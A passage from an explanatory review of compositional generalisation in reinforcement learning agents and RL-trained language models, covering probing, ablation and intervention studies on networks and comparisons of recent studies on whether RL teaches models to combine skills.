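Other conditions of the theorem also fail in reinforcement learning. The theorem assumes a fixed encoder, but reinforcement learning normally changes the whole network. An agent's training data depend on its actions, and it learns from rewards instead of correct labels. Researchers also usually train an agent on one set of combinations, so they can't tell whether every other allowed set would have led to the same behaviour. The vision researchers describe stability as an idealisation and leave relaxing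 it to future work.

Conversely, an agent can have the required structure and still fail. The six-digit task descriptor for the IIWA with the plate, 100 010, is the sum of an arm part, 100 000, and an object part, 000 010. Any change of arm is perpendicular to any change of object. Every agent that receives this descriptor, including those that fail every zero-shot test, therefore has an additive representation at its input. Finding the same structure deeper in the network would be more informative if the agent had to identify the components from images or experience. Even then, researchers would have to show that the agent uses the structure to act.

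### Which structural claims follow from success

The table lists four claims about an agent, ordered from least to most relevant to composition, and the assumptions that would let us infer each claim from the agent's success.

| Claim | Assumptions needed | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent isn't replaying a stored routine. | No stored routine works on the test tasks, and nothing outside training supplied one. | elimination |
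| Its behaviour encodes the transition probabilities. | It does well on deep goals in a finite, unchanging environment. | proof |
| Its representation is a sum of perpendicular parts. | Linear readouts generalise perfectly, and agree, from every allowed training set. | proof, for two-valued concepts |
| It has separate parts that it reuses to act. | No other explanation accounts for its success as well. | inference to the best explanation |

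Of the four claims, the one that matters most for composition is the only one with neither a proof nor a straightforward test. The choice of tasks also matters most for this claim, because tasks with interacting components and swapped roles leave fewer alternative explanations for an agent's success.

### What "understanding" would add

Whether an agent with all four properties has compositional understanding depends on what understanding is. On a capacity account, which resembles the definition Block attacked, understanding is just the ability to respond correctly across the whole range of cases. Held-out tests then measure understanding directly, and the modular CompoSuite agent trained on 224 tasks largely understands its tasks. A supporter of this account must accept that the lookup machine understands conversation, or add a condition about how a system produces its replies.

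Block holds that behaviour doesn't count as intelligent if the wrong kind of process produces it, but he doesn't require every intelligent being to use the same process. He says only that his imagined machine, which looks up stored answers, lacks a certain richness, perhaps to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. On this account, success on held-out tasks is some evidence of intelligence because it makes stored answers less likely, but it doesn't settle whether a network that blends neighbouring responses is rich enough.

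One proposal is to count a process as intelligent only if it avoids combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of cases that a lookup machine must store. Composition does this well, because a new axis of task variation multiplies the entries in a table but adds only a few modules to a modular agent. Block replies that this concedes his main point, because it defines intelligence partly by internal process. He also doubts that the definition works, since a clever version of his lookup machine might qualify if a process only has to postpone the explosion, and people might fail to qualify if it has to avoid the explosion altogether.

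Fodor and Pylyshyn's view of thought suggests a stricter account. The agent would need an internal part for the plate that contributes the same thing with every arm, and a general rule that uses that part. Success on unseen combinations is some evidence for this structure, but researchers would also have to look for the parts inside the network and test how changing them affects the agent's behaviour.

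Philosophers who write about scientific understanding often ask instead for the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. A robot with this ability could work out, without trying its usual grip on a rimless plate, that the grip would fail. The transition probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover would help answer such questions if they covered the rimless plate, but the agent itself would have to be able to use them. In Cifuentes's hidden-state case, the agent knows which outcome is more likely and then moves at random until that outcome occurs.

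## What has been found inside trained networks

Success on unseen combinations doesn't by itself show that an agent has separable parts, so some researchers look inside the network. They record its activations, the numbers its units produce, and try to read a task component from them. They also disable part of the network or change the activations to see how the agent's behaviour changes. Most of this work uses networks trained by supervised learning, which are easier to control than agents.

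### Probing: reading components from the activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something about the task from a network's activations. A linear probe works like the linear readouts in the proof about vision models, so it can compute little itself. Suppose two units in an agent's network produce these values.

| | Box | Plate |
|---|---|---|
| **IIWA** | (1, 3) | (4, 6) |
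| **Jaco** | (3, 1) | (6, 4) |

Neither unit identifies the arm by itself, but the first value minus the second is always −2 for the IIWA and 2 for the Jaco, and their sum is always 4 for the box and 10 for the plate. Linear probes could therefore recover both the arm and the object.

A network without separate parts can also pass this test. If it had one unit for each of the four tasks, a probe could detect the IIWA by adding the activations of two of these units. Researchers can rule this out by testing the probe on pairings it wasn't trained on. A probe that relied on such units would fail on a new pairing because it would have learned no weight for that pairing's unit.

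Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, used probes to test whether ordinary networks represent components when they succeed. Each task was a mathematical function built from a few modules, such as three out of 16, and the network had to compute the function's output for any input. The researchers specified the task in several ways and held out some combinations of modules. The table gives scores on the held-out tasks, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

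| How the network learns which task it faces | Modules readable from the task information | Modules readable from the third layer | Success on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **List of modules** | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| **Written instruction** | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| **List scrambled by another network** | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| **Solved examples only** | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The last row resembles the few-shot test. A linear probe could decode the modules from the network's third layer but not from the examples themselves, so the network had converted the examples into something close to a task descriptor. However, the examples came with correct answers, not rewards.

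The modules were easier to read out from networks that did better on unseen combinations. When Redhardt and colleagues varied the size of the network, how readable the modules were accounted for 84% to 93% of the variation in success, depending on how the task was specified. In networks that failed, information about the modules faded in the deeper layers, even when the network received the plain list of modules. They also reproduced their main results on scaling and task information with policies for a grid world whose rewards combine several parts.

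The proof shows that success implies the components are recoverable. If a network answers correctly more than 99% of the time, and any two tasks have the same answer for fewer than 80% of inputs, then some decoder can identify the task at least 90% of the time. This result is weaker than it sounds, because one such decoder runs the network on many inputs and picks the task whose answers match best, which would also work on a lookup table. The stronger finding, that a linear probe is enough, comes from experiments rather than the proof.

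Larger networks trained on more tasks did better if training covered the modules well. Success dropped noticeably when a few modules were rarely practised, much as it did with restricted sampling in CompoSuite. Size alone may not help. *COGITAO* (2025) compared networks with 1, 5 and 25 million weights on visual puzzles and found no noticeable improvement on unseen compositions, but it kept the training set at 100,000 examples.

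A network may not use a component even if a probe can read it from the network's activations. Uselis and colleagues found that vision models can contain decodable information about a property without supporting correct answers on new combinations. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines robot policies that succeed in over 90% of attempts on a simulated benchmark but fail when the object is moved a few centimetres. Probes can easily read the instruction from the policies' activations, but the policies may be repeating a movement towards the object's original position.

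### Ablation: removing a part

Ablating part of a network means disabling it, for example by setting its weights to zero. In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts to lift each object with each arm. Disabling 50 units cuts its success with plates to 10% for every arm, but its success with other objects only to 85%. This would be good evidence that the agent depends on those units to lift plates, whichever arm it uses. If success had fallen only when the IIWA arm lifted plates, the units would be specific to that combination, which would suggest memorisation.

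Ablation doesn't show what the removed units did. They may have provided the fine finger control that an edge grip needs, without representing plates. If behaviour doesn't change when units are removed, they may still have been in use, because other units can perform the same function.

#### Two adders where one would do

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for parts of trained networks that serve more than one purpose. In one task, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. A network could in principle learn addition once and use the same part for both pairs.

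After training, the researchers froze the weights and learned a mask that kept as few of them as possible while preserving the network's ability to compute a + b. Then they reversed the mask, removing only those weights. The table gives the accuracy of a recurrent network; guessing would score about 1%.

| | Whole network | Only the weights for a + b | Without the weights for a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
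| **a + b** | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| **c + d** | 100% | 1% | 100% |

The network had learned addition separately for each of the two sums. A feedforward network, which has no memory, gave a similar but less clear result: without the weights for a + b, it scored 20% on that sum and 94% on the other. In another experiment, where addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, the networks developed partly separate weights for the two operations. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks tend to specialise but don't reuse parts. They suggest that routing is the difficulty, because the weights that carry numbers to a shared adder would also have to put them in a form it can use.

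They found something similar in SCAN, a toy language in which "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP. After the networks had learned to carry out all kinds of commands, the researchers trained a mask to keep only the weights needed for a subset of them. In this subset, other verbs were combined with other words, but "jump" never was. If the networks applied one rule for "twice" to every verb, the remaining weights should have been enough for "jump twice". But accuracy fell sharply on the combinations missing from the subset. In one network, the mask had removed almost half of the final-layer weights for the output JUMP.

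Csordás and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks use special weights for particular combinations. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a network with a single part for "twice" could also fail. The subset didn't require a connection from "jump" to that part, so the mask might have removed the connection and left the rule intact.

Some networks reuse parts. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers given either directly or through variables. The networks used the same addition module in both cases and generalised to unseen combinations of variables and numbers. Transformers have an attention mechanism that can copy information from one position to another, which may have made it easier to route the numbers to the shared module. But Csordás and colleagues also found combination-specific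 weights in transformers, so attention can't be the whole explanation.

#### Separate parts for separate rules

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether networks divide a single task into subroutines. In one task, the network saw four images, each with two shapes, and had to find the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape was inside the other and touching it. The fourth image lacked at least one of these relations. A network could solve the task by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by comparing each image with a stored template for both together.

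The researchers learned a mask that kept only the weights needed to judge "inside". If the network has separate subroutines, the masked network should do well when the odd image breaks the "inside" rule and worse when it breaks the "touching" rule. Removing those weights instead should reverse this pattern. If the network uses one template, accuracy should fall equally on both kinds of question.

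The expected pattern appeared in many image networks and in a small language model that checked grammatical agreement, but not everywhere. In networks that had to judge both the number of shapes and whether they touched, a small separate part handled "touching", while "number" was spread more widely. Three of the patterns, including the one for "number" in this task, did not differ significantly from those in networks with random weights. The comparison with random weights is needed because a search through millions of weights can find a subnetwork that performs a task even if the original network never used it that way.

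This result is compatible with the duplicate adders, because a network can have separate parts for "inside" and "touching" and still learn a second "inside" part for another task. Composition on the grid of arms and objects requires both separation and reuse. Lepori and colleagues looked only for separation, and they say future work must clarify how it relates to generalisation. Their method also requires the researcher to decide in advance which subroutines to look for.

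### Intervention: changing a representation

In an intervention, researchers alter an agent's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. For example, they could average the activations over many plate tasks and subtract the average over many box tasks. If adding this difference while the agent faces a box makes it reach for the edge, the representation affects its grip.

To test composition, researchers could calculate the difference with the IIWA and add it while the agent controls the Jaco. If the Jaco then reached for the edge in its own way, the agent would have a plate representation that works across arms. Researchers should also try random changes of the same size, because a large enough disturbance may change any behaviour.

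#### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes and interventions to study an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model for predicting the effects of its actions. Its recurrent network has three layers, each updated three times before every move.

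The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes that used the agent's activations did far better than probes that used the board. Together, the predictions from the activations formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as they should if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

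To test whether these plans affected behaviour, the researchers built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the activations for squares on the short route to represent "never", and those for one other square to represent the first step of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route, and how often it did so after random changes of similar size.

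| Layer changed | Agent's own route | With random changes | Route of a box | With random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| **2** | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| **3** | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied greatly, so disturbing the short route can be enough to divert the agent. The trained vectors still did much better, and the agent carried out whole alternative routes, which is strong evidence that it uses the representations to choose its actions. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and another game, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

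Planning is different from composition, though. An agent plans if it chooses actions by predicting where they lead, and the earlier example of numbered states showed that it can do this without representing arms and objects separately. An agent could also combine an arm part with a plate part to produce the right command without looking ahead.

The Sokoban agent's plans are modular in that they consist of the same few concepts applied to each square. The agent also formed plans in puzzles with extra boxes and targets. But the researchers didn't withhold particular combinations of components from training, and they probed for the agent's future moves rather than the parts of a task. The network's layout also matches the grid, which makes separate representations for each square easy to learn.

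Similar methods work on robots. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a linear probe to read features of a robot's behaviour from the model's activations, then steers that behaviour by making small changes to the activations, without retraining the model.

### Identical outputs, different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. The researchers can also draw each internal unit's activity as a picture.

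The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that produced them. The second started from random weights and was trained with gradient descent, the standard method, to copy the finished skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one particular weight opens and closes the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing any weight distorts the skull haphazardly.

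Kumar, Clune and colleagues call the evolved organisation unified and factored, because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They call the other fractured and entangled, and suspect that it is common in large models. Both networks perform perfectly on familiar inputs despite their very different internals, so if the researchers are right, good performance doesn't guarantee good internal structure. But training covered the whole picture, so neither network had to deal with an unseen combination, and the comparison doesn't tell us whether both kinds could succeed equally well on held-out tasks.

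One objection is that the trained network may only look disorganised because the researchers examined single units. In the example with two units, neither identified the arm alone, but the difference between them did. The researchers reply that they also examined combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, and the trained network's did not.

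The evolved network is also an unusual standard of comparison, because visitors repeatedly chose images whose variations they found interesting. This may favour networks that vary in orderly ways, whereas the trained network only had to match a target. The researchers accept that other uses of gradient descent might produce better structure, and later work supports this.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's wiring but trained new weights by gradient descent, and its units became partly orderly. Starting from a densely connected network and repeatedly removing units that nearly duplicated others also helped, but three standard ways of shrinking a network to the same size did not. The best depth varied from picture to picture. They measured composition by the share of weights that can change slightly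 without making the picture unrecognisable to an image-reading AI model. This measure is rough because a weight that hardly affects the picture also counts.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, encouraged regular structure directly by training a second network to compress the main network's activations and rewarding the main network for being easy to compress. They tested this on a small transformer learning a form of division on pairs of numbers, with some pairs held out. The median run reached 99% accuracy on the held-out pairs in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. This links encouraging regular structure to faster generalisation to new combinations, although the ordinary network also generalised eventually.

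Lehman and Stanley (2026), two of the original researchers, found another practical difference in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They started with networks that computed the absolute value function, y = |x|, and repeatedly retrained them on positive numbers only, first to a slightly different slope and then back again. Ordinary networks increasingly lost the correct answers for negative numbers. Hand-built networks that represented the function's symmetry once could adjust both sides together and forgot much less, but changing the slope by too much at once could break their structure too.

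Researchers could try this on agents by retraining one to hold plates more gently with the IIWA arm, then checking how it holds them with the Jaco arm. If the agent uses a single component for plates with both arms, its grip with the Jaco should change too, and its other skills should remain intact. Two agents with equal scores on every existing combination could respond quite differently to this retraining.

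### Looking inside agents tested on new combinations

Few studies of reinforcement learning agents measure both internal structure and success on unseen combinations. The closest work uses simpler settings or other kinds of training. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) uses a minimal grid world to study how generalisation to new combinations relates to the way a network's internal representation divides into factors. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) trains linear probes to identify which basic skill a robot policy is using and measures the policy's zero-shot and few-shot success on held-out tasks.

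This second design could show whether readable skills predict success before practice, after practice, or both. To show that the readable skills cause the success, researchers would have to change how the policy represents one skill and check the effect on combinations it had never practised.

### When behaviour and internals disagree

An agent may succeed on many unseen combinations even if researchers can't find separable parts in it. The SCAN networks come close to this, because they could carry out the full range of commands but seemed to rely on weights specific to particular combinations. They had been trained on commands of every kind, so a large set of narrow routines could have covered the test.

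Failing to find parts is also weak evidence that there are none. Researchers can test their method on a hand-built modular network whose parts they already know. If the method misses those parts, a negative result elsewhere means little. If it reliably finds them but finds none in the successful agent, the agent's ability is still real, but composition is no longer the obvious explanation.

Conversely, an agent can have separable parts and still fail on new combinations, as the modular CompoSuite agent did with 56 training tasks. Lepori and colleagues describe a hypothetical compositional system that gives a wrong answer even though its parts combine as designed. It represents colour and shape separately but has a strong bias towards red, so it labels a blue circle as a red circle.

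Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in behaviour in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They tested a transformer that had trained on many small artificial languages and had to work out the rules of a new one from 14 examples. It scored 95.2% on the standard test, but it could still fail to apply two rules together even when it answered both parts of the chain correctly. The researchers argue that behaviour can reveal such failures but can't establish that a network has learned the rules. To establish that, they would want to recover an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations that also predicts its answers, which is more than finding a circuit for one task.

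Interventions could help explain why an agent with separable parts fails. Suppose it can't lift a dumbbell with the IIWA. Researchers could record its dumbbell representation during a successful lift with the Jaco and insert it while the agent controls the IIWA. If the agent now succeeds, it probably had the skill but had failed to identify the object or read the descriptor. If it still fails, and the same insertion works with other arms, the problem is more likely in how it combines the dumbbell part with the IIWA.

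## Language models trained by reinforcement learning, and robot policies

Most of the agents described so far started with random weights, so researchers knew exactly which tasks they had practised. Large language models start reinforcement learning after a great deal of other training, much of it undocumented. This makes it harder to guarantee that a combination is unseen and to interpret success on it.

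A language model is a neural network trained on a huge collection of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This stage is called pretraining. Researchers can then train the model further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

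Most of the studies below use GRPO or a close variant, which compares several of the model's answers to the same problem. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes the four right answers more likely and the other twelve less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every answer earns the average reward and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Prompts, worked examples and unknown training data

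The prompt, the text that the model receives, is the task descriptor. It can name the parts of a task in ordinary words, so a new combination doesn't need a new format. Worked examples in the prompt provide few-shot experience, and the model has to infer the task from them while its weights stay fixed. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that the model must recognise that a task is a composition and match each basic skill to the right step. Agents face the same identification problem in the few-shot test.

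With a pretrained model, however, nobody can be sure that a combination is unseen. The training text is too large to search for every rewording of a task, and most academic researchers have no control over what went into it. Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning only partly solves this problem. It can show that reinforcement learning improved the score, but the model may already have had the ability and rarely used it.

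Researchers look for such hidden abilities by sampling many answers and measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1,000 of 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). As *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes, the sceptics' main evidence is that models without reinforcement learning match or overtake models trained with it when k is large. On this view, reinforcement learning only makes the model's existing solutions more frequent.

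Because the training data is unknown, researchers invent tasks. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, gave meaningless names such as func_16 to 25 functions that change a string of letters. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used biographies of invented people. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gave the numbers from 0 to 10 random labels, so that e10 might mean 7 in one problem and 8 in another.

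Even when invented tasks keep particular combinations out of the pretraining text, the text still contains the general idea of combining things. Yuan and colleagues write their problems as nested Python functions, and their model's pretraining text almost certainly included a vast number of those. Success can therefore show that the model applied a familiar way of combining to new parts, but not that it learned this way of combining from rewards.

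### Learning to combine invented functions

Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, what each function does. The model produced practice solutions with the definitions provided. The researchers then removed the definitions and trained the model on its correct solutions, so it had to learn what each function's name meant.

One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another doubles every letter. Removing repeats first turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "ttiihheeaass", while doubling first gives a final answer of "tiheas". The model therefore has to represent the order of the functions, whereas a list of components is enough to identify a CompoSuite task.

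The researchers then divided the functions into two sets, trained the model on combinations from one set, and tested it on combinations from the other. No training pair shared a function with a test pair, so any success is unlikely to come from copying or blending similar training examples. The table gives the scores on the test combinations.

| Training in the second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
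|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning on single functions** | under 25% | near 0% |
| **Imitating its own correct answers on pairs** | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| **Reinforcement learning on pairs** | 64% | 27% |

Practising single functions made the model about 90% accurate on them but taught it little about combining them. Practising pairs helped only when the model learned by reinforcement learning, not by rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers.

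With four functions, the model trained on pairs scored about 15%. If its mistakes on each function were independent, its 64% on pairs would imply 80% accuracy per function, and so 51% with three functions and 41% with four. The actual scores are much lower, so longer chains must cause some further difficulty. This may be partly because some functions lengthen the string, which makes the next step harder.

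The model's mistakes also changed. On problems with three functions, the models without reinforcement learning on pairs ignored the composition in more than half of their failures. The model trained on pairs never did this, and 55% of its failures came from getting a single function wrong. A model that composes functions would be expected to fail in this way. The comparison exaggerates the change, though, because the researchers could only count a single-function mistake when the model had understood the structure of the problem.

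The improvement carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs raised it to 35%. A model that had practised pairs but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. The model may have transferred a general habit of working through a problem in stages, which helps only if it can already carry out each stage.

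Yuan and colleagues also tested the sceptics' claim that reinforcement learning only brings out solutions the model already produces occasionally. On easy problems, the model without reinforcement learning caught up as the number of attempts rose. But on problems with five functions, the gap grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. This is good evidence against the claim, but it can't exclude an extremely rare ability, because a solution that appears once in a million attempts has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,024.

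### Pretraining on known data

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small transformer themselves, so they knew what it had been trained on before reinforcement learning. They first trained it to rewrite strings of symbols one simple step at a time, then rewarded it only for a correct final answer.

After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. It first became more reliable at the simple steps. It then began to replace several successive steps with one, or carry out independent steps together, and reused these merged steps in other problems. A model trained to imitate its own correct answers improved quickly at first but levelled off, and produced many invalid shortcuts.

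Reinforcement learning produced new strategies only if pretraining had organised the simple steps into procedures that could later be compressed. The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model found compressed solutions in 16 attempts that the original rarely found in 1,024. Some of its merged steps also worked with new variables and on a type of problem that training had not required it to solve.

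### Bouncing balls and mathematics

Two studies with several researchers in common reached opposite results after training models only on single skills.

*RL Grokking Recipe* trained Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate objects bouncing inside a container and report their positions at a given time. The training problems covered six skills separately, including gravity, a moving container and several objects at once, with 1,000 problems for each skill. The model received almost no reward for about 200 training steps, then its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70%. On unseen combinations, such as gravity with a moving container, success rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%.

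The researchers suggest that programs are easy to combine because the model can merge separate pieces of code. Gravity may need a few lines that change an object's speed, and a moving container a few lines that change the position of the walls. The model still has to put these pieces together correctly, but it doesn't have to work out the combined motion, because the computer does that when it runs the program.

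Bouncing balls are also a popular informal test of coding models, so the pretraining data probably included many programs that simulate them. The model's low scores before reinforcement learning show that it couldn't reliably write the combined programs, but it may have seen similar ones.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. Success on single skills often rose a lot, in one case by nearly 70 points from 13%. On problems that needed both skills, most gains were small, around 6 points, and some were zero. The best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a similar one reduced the gain.

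One of their examples shows how demanding these combinations are. The model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, finding the real roots of a polynomial, the ordinary numbers at which it equals zero. The test then asks for the greatest common divisor of

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

and

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4).

The answer is x² + 1. The only real root of the first polynomial is 1, and those of the second are 2 and −2, so a model that compares their real roots will find no match and may wrongly answer that the polynomials have no common factor. To succeed, it has to factor the polynomials in another way or use the method for whole numbers, which also works for polynomials.

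The researchers chose these problems because they wanted tests that a model couldn't pass by using one skill after the other. A model that fails may have both skills but lack the extra idea that connects them, so failure is weak evidence that it can't combine skills in familiar ways.

### Practising single steps or whole tasks

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training on parts of tasks with training on whole tasks. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

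The researchers trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on problems longer than those in training. When insertions and deletions alternated, training on single steps gave little or no improvement on composed problems. Training on composed problems clearly improved performance on them, and worked about as well for single steps as training on single steps.

The difference was greatest when the model had to work on separate branches and later combine their results. Models trained on single steps did those steps almost perfectly, but their success rate on the whole task fell quickly to nearly zero as problems grew longer. Models trained on whole tasks did much better, though their success rate also fell sharply.

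A theorem in the study helps to explain why success on single steps may not carry over. If every mistake ruins the final answer, then

probability of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε

where ε is the error rate on single-step practice problems. C is a coverage factor, which is large when whole tasks often lead to situations that are rare in single-step practice. Suppose a situation makes up 1% of the practice problems but occurs in every whole task. A model that always fails in that situation and never fails elsewhere has an error rate of only 1% in practice, but it fails every whole task. C is at least 100 here, so the theorem can't promise anything better.

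Generalising from whole tasks to single steps is easier than the reverse. A model that usually completes whole tasks must usually get their first step right, so it should also do well on single-step problems that resemble those first steps.

The comparison favours the models trained on whole tasks in that they practised more operations in total. Both groups trained for the same number of updates, but each composed problem contains several operations. This could explain why the models trained on whole tasks did so well on single steps. It explains the composed results less convincingly, because the other models already did the individual steps almost perfectly in the branching task and still failed to combine them.

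In a small test on a practical task, the researchers trained a model to carry out users' requests by calling software functions. Training on requests that needed one call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while training on multi-call requests helped with both.

### Whether composed examples must come first

Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can't teach composition from scratch. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic with the relabelled numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it had to find the unknown starting number. A composed problem joined several of these, with the answer to one part used as an input to the next.

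Two versions of the same model first learned from worked solutions, but only one version's solutions included two-part problems. Both then trained on three- to five-part problems with reinforcement learning. The version that had seen two-part solutions improved substantially on new problems of this kind. The other had learned the individual skills but didn't improve at all.

The researchers say this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without worked examples of composition. A difference in starting difficulty may explain much of the conflict. Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with two functions, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three or more parts. GRPO can't learn from a problem on which every answer fails. With eight answers per problem, the chance of at least one success is 0.8% for a model that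 succeeds once in a thousand attempts, compared with 57% for a model that succeeds once in ten.

The worked two-part solutions may therefore have taught the model how to compose, or they may only have made it succeed often enough to learn how from the rewards. Training a model by reinforcement learning on two-part problems, without worked two-part solutions, would distinguish these explanations.

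Another experiment in the same study supports a more modest view of what reinforcement learning adds. Models were first trained on solutions that worked forwards from the start of a problem, backwards from the end, or a mixture of the two. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, the forward-only model's success rate barely changed, from 57.0% to 58.3%. The mixed model's rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, mainly because it learned which of the methods it already had suited each kind of problem.

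Cheng and colleagues found that the order of training matters in another way. To answer their questions, the model has to follow a chain of facts, for example to find the occupation of a magazine editor's business partner. The two single skills are recalling facts from training and finding facts in the prompt. The table gives Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on questions that need both, after training on worked answers but before reinforcement learning.

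| Worked answers used in training | Familiar chains | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single skills only** | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| **Both skills together** | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The model trained on both skills together scored 76% in the middle column, the only one that tests unseen combinations in the sense used here. Cheng and colleagues emphasise the fall from 90% to 18% and describe it as memorisation, but the last column includes relations that the model had never practised using. Imitation therefore taught it to recombine familiar relations fairly well, but not to handle new ones.

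Reinforcement learning on the combined questions then greatly improved the model that had learned the two skills separately, including on new relations, but helped little when the model had started with combined questions. A model that had learned only one of the skills also did not generalise well.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies. "None" means that the researchers provided no composed solutions before reinforcement learning, although pretraining may have included some.

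| Study | Composed solutions beforehand | Practised by reinforcement learning | Tested on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | none | pairs of functions | pairs of other functions | 64% |
| *RL Grokking Recipe* | none | single coding skills | two skills in one program | 60–70% |
| *OMEGA* | none | single maths skills | problems that merge two skills | mostly little or no gain |
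| He and colleagues | none | single operations | sequences of operations | little or no gain |
| He and colleagues | none | sequences of operations | longer sequences | clear gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | none | three to five parts | new problems of the same kind | no gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | two parts | three to five parts | new problems of the same kind | large gain |
| Cheng and colleagues | none, but both single skills | questions that need both skills | new chains of facts | large gain |

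Differences in training explain several apparent disagreements. Yuan and colleagues are optimists in this debate, but their model also learned little about combining functions from practising them one at a time. They suggest that *OMEGA* found so little transfer because its training never rewarded composition. The bouncing-ball result is the main exception, although the programming language did some of the combining there.

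The two studies also use "unseen" differently. Yuan and colleagues tested functions that had never appeared in any combination during reinforcement learning, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested new problems of the kind that the model was practising. The second test was easier, but the model without two-part solutions still failed, so its failure more likely came from a lack of early successes than from the novelty of the test problems.

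The evidence best supports the view that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has in new ways, provided that training rewards some combinations and the model succeeds at them often enough to learn. Developers can set up such training without writing new problems. *Composition-RL* (2026), for example, joins existing problems into harder ones.

None of these studies includes a control like the matched null boards, which have similar statistics but no compositional rules, so some of the gains may come from regularities that the researchers didn't notice.

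### New combinations and longer problems

Many of these tests use longer problems than those in training, so they don't separate the ability to combine skills in new ways from the ability to handle long problems. A model that can apply one function after another may fail on ten functions because it loses track of the steps, even if every pair appeared in training. Another model may solve long problems by repeating one procedure, without combining parts in a new way.

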